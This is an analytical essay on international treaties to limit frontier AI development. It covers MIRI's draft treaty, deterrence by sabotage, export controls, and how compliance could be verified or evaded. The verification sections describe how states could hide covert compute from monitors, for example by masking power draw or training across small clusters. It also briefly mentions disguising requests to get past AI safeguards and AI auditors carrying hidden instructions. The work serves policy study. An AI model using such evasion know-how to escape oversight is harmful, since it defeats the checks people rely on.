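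The trade measures weren't the only reason the ozone treaty worked. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes, and China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to help pay for the switch. Similarly, very few companies can make AI chips. But a government that gives up frontier AI has no substitute to buy, so it would probably expect more in return than the ozone fund offered.

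The economist William Nordhaus generalised the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would meet a common carbon price and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, voluntary agreements without penalties collapsed to almost nothing, while modest tariffs could hold a large club together. The club became harder to sustain as the carbon price rose, which matters for AI because a halt could cost participating countries far more than a low carbon price would.

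No government has tried the full version of Nordhaus's idea. The Climate Club that the G7 countries started has no tariffs, and the EU's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement depends on how a product was made, not on whether its country of origin belongs to a club. The evidence for the idea is therefore mostly theoretical. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research by Hoffman and others that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. It also describes a proposal by Trager and others to use trade as an incentive in an AI agreement, and compares this to how the EU keeps AI systems that break its rules off its market.

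**The NPT** relies more on benefits. States that give up nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are only nine. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did American alliances, which protected countries such as Germany and Japan without their needing nuclear weapons of their own.

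Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The incentive to join has also weakened. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology without signing the NPT, partly because the United States wanted India as a partner. A government that stayed out of an AI limit could reasonably hope for similar treatment if it were important enough.

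The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it because their weapons don't cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. An AI limit meant to slow job losses or reduce the number of dangerous models could also survive with a few states outside it. But a limit meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system would fail if even one state outside it built one.

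### A treaty built around Washington and Beijing

MIRI designed its draft treaty for this harder case. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles, which they present as an example for negotiators to revise. The ones that bear most on who joins, and on what happens to those who don't, are these:

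- **Article I** commits parties not to build superintelligence and to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from building it.
- **Article III** creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states can join the Council later.
- **Article IV** bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Models that already exist may get no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
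- **Article V** gives parties 120 days to put every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.
- **Article VI** tells parties to refuse, by default, to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Parties may normally sell chips to one another.
- **Article VII** lets parties keep using their AI chips for permitted work, such as running existing models, as long as inspectors can monitor them.
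- **Article VIII** restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help people evade monitoring, or improve AI chips. Parties may not fund, teach or host prohibited research elsewhere.
- **Article XII** allows action against any state or other actor that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Parties would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres.
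- **Article XV** requires a party that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

The treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than it may sound. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, took about four times that much, so the treaty would have forbidden it. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. They chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The treaty would not recall existing models, many of which have public weights, but it would stop their owners from improving them much.

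The draft combines the methods of the Montreal Protocol and the NPT. It would cut off outsiders' access to new chips and let members keep using theirs. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow if the United States and China lead. They think that if the two countries agreed on a halt but nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

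The second-tier countries all depend on foreign processors, so the United States and China could probably delay any of them for years by jointly refusing to supply chips. Withholding chips would work much less well against the United States or China, which have their own chip designers. An agreement could therefore survive for a while without most of the second tier, but it would need both the United States and China.

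Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 essay that also puts the United States and China at the centre. The essay proposes a deal between all major powers in which the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown". Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wanted superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop instead of one year.

Third countries might object to how little say they would have. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can amend the treaty for everyone by consensus among its members. A country such as India would be accepting limits that the United States and China could later tighten without its vote. Scher and colleagues reply that fewer decision-makers can respond faster to a fast-changing technology, and that negotiators could add powerful states to the Council. This would help the states that were added, but each of them would also get a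 veto.

Article XII has a legal problem because only parties promise not to treat justified action under it as aggression. A non-party could call a strike on its data centre an armed attack and respond with force. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent, and training a model is much further from an attack than massing troops on a border.

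### Leaving because of a holdout

A state might join a limit and later find that a non-party was overtaking it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this problem for an agreement between China and the members of NATO, with some weaker developers outside. It considers whether a party could rely on the Vienna Convention's rule about a fundamental change of circumstances, and names a non-party's chance to build more advanced AI as a likely case. But the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Negotiators who had spent months discussing holdouts could hardly claim they had not foreseen this one, so they would be wise to provide for it in the treaty.

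Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice. He imagines a non-party that has just acquired enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest comparable construction so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice immediately could leave before the non-party was ready.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, would make a party wait a year to leave, by which time it would have lost the chips it needed to compete. This keeps members from racing whenever they suspect an outsider, but leaves them only sanctions, sabotage and war as remedies if a holdout succeeds. A four-month exit is less dangerous in that respect, but a false rumour about a holdout could then bring down the whole agreement.

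### How quickly a fixed threshold wears out

A limit on training compute does not limit capability, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, on which MIRI relies, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model that once needed k times the permitted compute can be trained within the limit after ln k / ln g years. For a model that needed ten times the permitted compute, with g = 3, that is 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years.

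| Original training compute | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough, if algorithms improve 3 times a year | If they improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10^25 (the EU threshold) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (an estimate for GPT-5) | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The limit on chip clusters would become less effective in the same way. If algorithms improved threefold each year, after about two and a half years a single H100 could do work that now takes 16. Authorities would then have to track individual chips to maintain the same protection, and eventually consumer computers. At that point, most states could become holdouts, because denying them large numbers of chips would no longer stop them.

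Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention would use up almost two years of the treaty's margin at once, perhaps before anyone outside the laboratory knew of it.

MIRI proposes restricting research as well as training, and lowering the thresholds when necessary. To hold capability steady at the threefold rate, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either Washington or Beijing could therefore keep a threshold that had become too high by withholding approval.

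Progress under a treaty would probably be slower than in the table. The threefold estimate comes from years in which researchers could publish freely and run large experiments, and a ban would take away much of their funding and computing power. But the research restrictions would not bind scientists in non-party states, who could also use everything published before the ban. A compute limit that leaves out capable states would therefore delay advanced AI rather than prevent it, and the length of the delay would depend heavily on how many good researchers stay outside.

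### Could middle powers act first?

If neither superpower wants a limit, other states could start without them. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its initial signatories came from countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the UAE. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the signatories wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN body to verify compliance. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that the United States, China and India did not sign. The call contains proposals about safety standards but no cap on development.

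*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much tougher plan. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. As a non-member moved closer to superintelligence, members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually cut it off from their economies. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence. The plan is meant to push countries into a system of inspections and training limits such as MIRI's.

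None of this would apply until the members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. A country could therefore sign early without facing American or Chinese retaliation alone. Together, the EU and India would probably meet both conditions, since the EU produces over a sixth of world output and India has over a sixth of the world's people. India's absence from the September call suggests it would be hard to recruit.

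Middle powers have little computing capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 and the EU's at about 5. Middle powers have more influence over the supply chain, through Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, and they are also valuable customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that these countries should open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and testing before release.

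The main objection is that Washington and Beijing could break up such a coalition by pressuring its members one at a time. Many depend on the United States for defence as well as technology. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), calls smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" and expects AI to make this worse.

The United States already has a rival club. Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* cites a Reuters report that the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI frameworks. Japan and South Korea, two of the countries with the most influence over chips, are already members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, and would have to defy their main ally to join a rival one. Kazakhstan was the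 only country in both camps. The letter was a draft and could have changed, but it shows how a club with penalties can divide countries when a rival club exists.

Supporters can reply that joint retaliation would spread the burden of American or Chinese pressure, and that governments might accept a heavy burden if they believed their survival was at stake. Each superpower would also have a reason to join once the coalition was large, because its rival would then be isolated. But the plan acknowledges that even complete economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. The coalition looks better suited to setting safety standards and preparing a treaty than to forcing both superpowers to stop.

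### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain states that have not signed any agreement. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI without trying to stop it. It would first spy on the project and covertly interfere with training, then openly attack power supplies or computers, and if necessary bomb data centres. If each side expects this response, neither should try to gain that dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

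MAIM has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no ratification, so no state can exempt itself by refusing to join. But it works only if states can detect a dangerous project early enough to damage it. Progress in AI is harder to detect than a nuclear attack because it is gradual and may depend on an algorithm that a spy would not recognise. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its computers or put them underground.

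Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that deterrence may depend on early agreements against secrecy. For example, governments could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or start tracking AI chips. This would make the threat of sabotage more credible, but deterrence would lose some of the advantage of not needing a treaty.

The most serious objection is that a state could start a war over a project it had misjudged. If intelligence agencies examine 100 suspicious data centres, two of which are used for dangerous training, and they correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous sites but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they will accuse about seven sites, about five of them harmless. The United States and its allies made a similar mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to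 exist.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states could agree in advance on how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities and use inspections to reduce false alarms. Cyber attacks would give governments a less violent option than missiles. MIRI's *Summary* makes a similar case for its own treaty, which includes inspections and a process for settling disputes to give states alternatives to fighting. Both replies are reasonable, but these measures would only reduce the danger. MIRI's examples of past enforcement include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes there in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States, China and Russia have them, so an attack on any of their data centres would risk nuclear retaliation.

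### A lead kept through export controls

The United States could instead try to slow potential holdouts by denying them chips, while its own companies stay ahead. This doesn't require China to sign an agreement, and it is already American policy, most recently through the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

Better algorithms would shrink this lead too. The shares given in The Korea Times imply that the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. Suppose American companies stopped enlarging their training runs, and China's largest run could use a fifth as much compute as theirs. If algorithms improved threefold each year, China would match them in about 18 months without getting any more chips. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, it would take about 11 months. The calculation favors the United States because it leaves out new Chinese chips, smuggling and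 distillation.

The more basic objection is that export controls restrain Chinese developers but not American ones. They also make Beijing more suspicious of American proposals to slow down. Supporters can answer that a larger lead would make a voluntary American slowdown safer, and that Washington could relax the controls later as part of a deal.

That answer would be more convincing if China knew what it would have to do to get the chips. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could avoid the trade restrictions by joining or by proving that it met the same limits. The MIRI draft would give China access to chips on the same terms as the United States. The November 2026 rule makes no such offer, so it encourages China to make its own chips without giving it a reason to accept a limit.

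## How could anyone check that a limit is being kept?

A deal that gave China chips in return for restraint would need a way to check the restraint, and so would any other limit. Checking involves three tasks:

1. **Checking the sites a party has declared.** Inspectors know where the chips are and must establish what they are doing.
2. **Finding a party's covert project.** Inspectors may have a right to visit but don't know where to go.
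3. **Watching a non-party.** It admits no inspectors, so other states depend on their own intelligence.

A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless for another, so the claim that a limit "can be verified" means little until someone specifies the task.

### Declared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, sets out the most detailed plan for declared sites. It covers violations that need thousands of chips for several months. Operators would declare which chips they own and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work really ran, that the rules allowed it, that the same chips did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared chips. A cheat will target whichever check is easiest to evade, so three strong checks are of little use if the fourth is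 weak.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle do the whole job, and each has different weaknesses.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from it | How a state could cheat | What covers the gap | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models a chip used | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or have the maker add one | Separate devices that don't rely on the chip's honesty | On sale, but probably hackable |
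| Network taps | What data chips exchange | Encrypt the traffic, or keep the work where no tap reaches | Power sensors, which register work that sends no data | Designs |
| Physical sensors, plus re-running samples of work | How much computing took place, and whether declared results are real | Do hidden work that uses little energy, or fake the records | Chip features and taps | Laboratory tests |
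| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Use a small, loyal team | Technical layers, which don't depend on loyalty | Could start now |
| Interviews | What employees give away | Coach them to lie | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Messages, computer files and human sources | Counter-intelligence | Inspectors and devices on the site | In use |

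The first layer uses two features that some AI chips already have. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing the data to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But both features rely on the chip being checked, and its owner has physical access to it and might be able to tamper with it. Researchers on small budgets have broken similar features made by leading companies. If a flaw could not be fixed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

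The next two layers avoid this by using separate devices that both sides have examined. A network tap copies a random sample of the data moving between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced. To copy all of that data, engineers would have to redesign connectors that manufacturers package with the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would be easier to install but would not record data sent between the chips inside.

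Sensors can measure physical traces of computing, such as electricity use. If a company declares work that should have kept its chips busy for 60 per cent of a month, but the meter shows heavy power use all month, inspectors can ask the company to explain the difference. They can also rerun a random piece of the declared work on computers they trust and check that the results roughly match.

Power draw alone is a poor measure of how much computing a machine is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, while the total looks normal. In their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, power readings could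 not rule out hidden work equal to a large part of the machine's capacity. Re-running the declared work under known conditions, with further restrictions, cut that share to about 6 per cent in the best case.

At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even 6 per cent comes to about 6 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in two days. Sensors of this kind would therefore suit a high limit much better than a low one. They are also still at the laboratory stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) rests on measurements of the supply current of an Nvidia H200, whereas a large data centre holds tens of thousands of chips.

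Inspectors could also try to recognise training from its pattern of power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in records from a computing centre at MIT. At that rate, inspectors would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and probably more if operators disguised their work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

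Limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips is a cruder method, but it may work better. Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by MIRI, and give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions over the slow link, because that only requires sending out text. The link would hinder training a model across several groups, because chips that train together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters.

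Suppose the group produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 0.4 megabytes a second, which fits easily through a link capped at 10 megabytes a second. The gradients for a model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once through the same link would take more than five hours, and ordinary training requires sending them every few seconds. But the 128 chips could still train a model by themselves, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would have to return to check.

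### What inspectors could do now

Baker and colleagues think that states could, with little preparation, get some assurance from the three layers that rely on people, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Little money has gone into this research. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, enough to buy about 140 H100 chips.

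Physical access can often replace the devices, so inspectors don't have to wait for them. They could count the chips, put up cameras and stay on the site. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the parties could agree to switch those chips off, and inspectors can easily check that a machine has no power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat shutting down a whole site as the last resort that makes this part of the problem solvable.

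Today's methods can check declared sites, but they require each side to admit inspectors and give up some useful computing. Better verification devices would mainly reduce these burdens, and that could decide whether governments accept a limit.

### How small could a covert project be?

A covert project is harder to detect, because a small number of chips is enough to break a low limit. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table combines this figure with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 1,000 H100s and their equipment draw about 1 megawatt.

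| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | Would satellites notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1 MW | Probably not |
| 100 | 10 months | 0.1 MW | No |
| 16 | 5 years | 0.016 MW | No |

These times depend on how efficiently the operator uses the chips. If the operator used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and reached half of the chips' maximum speed, 16 chips would need only two years.

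One megawatt is roughly what 800 American homes use, so it would not stand out. Data centres look different from other buildings mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the difference in cooling equipment makes the result believable.

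Electricity records would help a little. A training run draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors visited 1,000 of 30,000 at random each year, they would have about a 3 per cent chance each year of visiting the one running the prohibited training. A careful state would also put its chips in a building that was not on the list.

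Satellites are much more useful for the largest projects. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. A state would struggle to hide anything that large, but Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a state that tried hard could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Following the chips

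Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend relying more on tracking chips than on looking for buildings. Inspectors would first use company records, declarations and visits to locate existing chips. They would then follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make advanced processors, the memory they use or the machines that print them. In the worst case, the parties could stop production until they had agreed on how to monitor it.

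Random checks make verification practical. If a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 300 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing. If the country has moved only 0.1 per cent, they need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Either number is manageable, provided each chip has an identity that is hard to fake.

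This works only for chips that someone has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 1,000 covert sites of 1,000 chips each. Even if the count were 99.9 per cent complete, some 20,000 chips would be missing.

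Even the Chinese government might not know where all the chips smuggled into China are, and a Chinese company that bought them illegally would have good reason not to declare them. An amnesty for owners who came forward would probably uncover more of these chips than a search would.

### Research leaves even less to find

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as researchers find more efficient methods, so MIRI wants to restrict research too. Research would be harder for inspectors to check than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under four days.

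Both figures are below the lowest thresholds in the MIRI draft (16 H100-equivalents and 10^22 FLOP), so about half of these innovations could have come from work that the treaty's chip rules would not cover. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a large scale, so a covert team would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster, and inspectors would be watching most of those. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody has published or declared. A team that made a secret discovery could then use it only on its own hidden chips.

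A ban would also deter many people. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate probably fits companies and universities better than a government that had ordered its own scientists to continue.

### The people who know

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking research restrictions. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as AI companies, and five to declared chips. Three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other eight are for covert projects and are mostly old police and intelligence methods, including search warrants, sting operations and interviews with researchers. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective.

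Governments have experience rewarding informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

The more people work on a covert project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a covert project that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent.

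The independence assumption is optimistic, because people in a police state share the same fears and the government can pick staff it trusts and watch them. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Western governments did not learn how large it was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A large staff makes exposure likely eventually, but perhaps not soon enough to stop a training run that lasts a month.

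Inspectors could also interview these people. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to question staff at the sites they visit. Interviewers can compare answers and look for contradictions, but they have no reliable way to detect a lie. American intelligence agencies screen their employees with polygraphs, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work for this purpose.

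If a tip names a place, inspectors need to get there quickly. The same convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An AI treaty could copy the rule, but a government might hesitate to accuse a nuclear power on one informant's word, and the accused could drive away a container of 100 chips before inspectors arrived. The right is still worth having, because moving the chips interrupts the work and gives more people something to report.

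### Watching a state that admits no inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether an agreement is being kept, with historical precedents and ways to evade each. Other states can't use any method that needs permission on a state that hasn't joined the agreement. They can still use national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted messages, along with suppliers' records and information from defectors.

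The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the arms control treaties of the 1970s not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, and later treaties repeated the promise. A country that hasn't joined an agreement has made no such promise, so it can cover its cooling equipment and encrypt its traffic without breaking any rule.

It may not bother to hide, since it isn't breaking the limit either. A training run the size of GPT-5's would take about 21,000 H100s three months and draw more than 20 megawatts. Outsiders would have a fair chance of finding the building if they knew roughly where to look, though searching a whole country for it would be harder than recognising it in a photograph. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes a warning from Epoch AI that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant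 amount of computing.

Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much outsiders rely on openness. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts start from news, satellite images and earlier research, then examine building permits and company disclosures, but a secretive state would publish no permits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the project had located sites with only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats images as an extra source that can support or correct existing lists.

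Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. A non-party's data centre could be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and the two look much the same from above. Other governments could estimate the most that a non-party was able to do, but they would need a spy, a hacked computer or a defector to learn what it was doing.

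Some states would be easier to monitor than others if they stayed outside an agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE import their processors, so suppliers' records would give a good estimate of what they have. The United States would be fairly easy to monitor because its companies publish so much and its journalists investigate the rest. China would be the hardest of the likely holdouts because it makes some of its own chips and has many others that nobody has recorded.

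### Three developments that make checking harder

Chinese chip production, training spread over many places and AI that does research would affect these methods differently.

| Method | Separate Chinese chip supply | Training spread over many sites | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Fails without access to Chinese factories | Still works, but must cover smaller groups of chips | Becomes more important, as chips replace researchers |
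| Satellites and power records | Little change | Each site may be too small to notice | Little change |
| Devices at declared sites | Chip features need trust in Chinese designs; outside sensors do not | Harder to recognise one part of a larger run | Must also check what models are working on |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Foreign suppliers' staff know less | More sites need more staff, who could talk | Fewer people know anything |
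| Intelligence | Fewer foreign sales records | More traffic between sites to intercept | Fewer people to recruit |

How much Chinese chips complicate verification depends on whether China joins the agreement. If it did, it would have to let foreign inspectors follow chips through the plants that make Huawei's processors, just as Taiwan and South Korea would have to open their plants. This would be more a political difficulty than a technical one, because modern chip factories are enormous and easy to find. If China stayed out, other states could only estimate its output, and current estimates for Huawei's main chip differ by a factor of two.

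Spreading a run over many sites is a more technical threat. Scher and Thiergart worry that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a state that wanted to cheat would have a strong incentive to try. The cap on data links is the best answer at sites that inspectors can reach, but it gets weaker as researchers learn to train with less communication. If a new method exchanged gradients 500 times less often and compressed them a hundredfold, 50,000 times less data would have to pass through the link. Scher therefore suggests that a treaty might also restrict research on decentralised training, though compliance with that restriction would need checking too.

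Automated AI research could weaken verification the most. A covert project now needs chips and rare experts, who may talk or whose absence from their old jobs may be noticed. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, which is few enough to keep track of. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

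Automating research has some advantages for inspectors. Reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a scientist writes, so a treaty could require operators to screen their models' work for forbidden research. But users might disguise their requests, as people already do to get around safeguards, and nobody would screen the models on hidden chips. A limit agreed before AI can do most research would therefore be easier to check than one agreed afterwards.

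### Would inspection expose secrets?

Companies and armies have good reason to object to inspectors. A data centre holds model weights worth billions of dollars, training methods, users' private data and perhaps military work. An enemy could also use a list of data centres to choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this sort of risk when they gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

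The main technical proposal for checking the rest is to let a lot of information into a secure place and almost none out. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers in a room inside another room. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers in the inner room, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The inspected side puts its model in, the inspectors run their tests on it, and only an answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

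The size of model weights makes them easier to protect under this design. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte. If the inspectors could carry out one kilobyte a day, copying the model would take more than two million years.

Limits on the amount of data don't protect ideas, which are much smaller than weights. An engineer could describe a valuable training method in a few sentences, which fit easily into a kilobyte. The inspected side could ask to approve the exact form of every answer, or have software run the tests so that nobody reads the code. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually act as auditors, since their operators can erase their memory afterwards. But both sides would have to trust the auditor, and nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI system has no hidden instructions.

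The devices could also be used for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, the parties could agree on a single simple design, publish it, supervise its manufacture and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection. This would be slow, but easier for a simple power sensor than for an AI chip with billions of transistors.

Some checks, such as counting chips, measuring the speed of a cable and confirming that a machine is off, reveal almost nothing about a model. They work better for a cap on training than for a rule about what models may do, because checking that kind of rule requires testing the model.

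### Would rivals refuse?

A government can reject inspectors even if they would protect its secrets well. In 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return to its nuclear bases, although a treaty in force gave them the right to do so. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. China would therefore be unlikely to accept monitoring features built into an American company's chips, and the United States would be equally unlikely to accept them in Huawei's.

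Separate sensors designed by both countries would answer that complaint. Countries could also send fewer inspectors. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes replacing on-site visits in nuclear arms control with "cooperative technical means". Under a similar arrangement for AI, a state might shut down a data centre at an agreed time while the other side's satellites measured how it cooled. This would confirm that the site was off, but not what the chips did once they were running again.

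Governments that refuse inspections may later accept them. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for decades, then accepted them in a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, after a change of leader and at a time when it wanted the agreement. Some Chinese experts already favour an international standard for safety tests, but it is unknown whether Beijing would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and Washington has not offered to admit Chinese inspectors to American ones.

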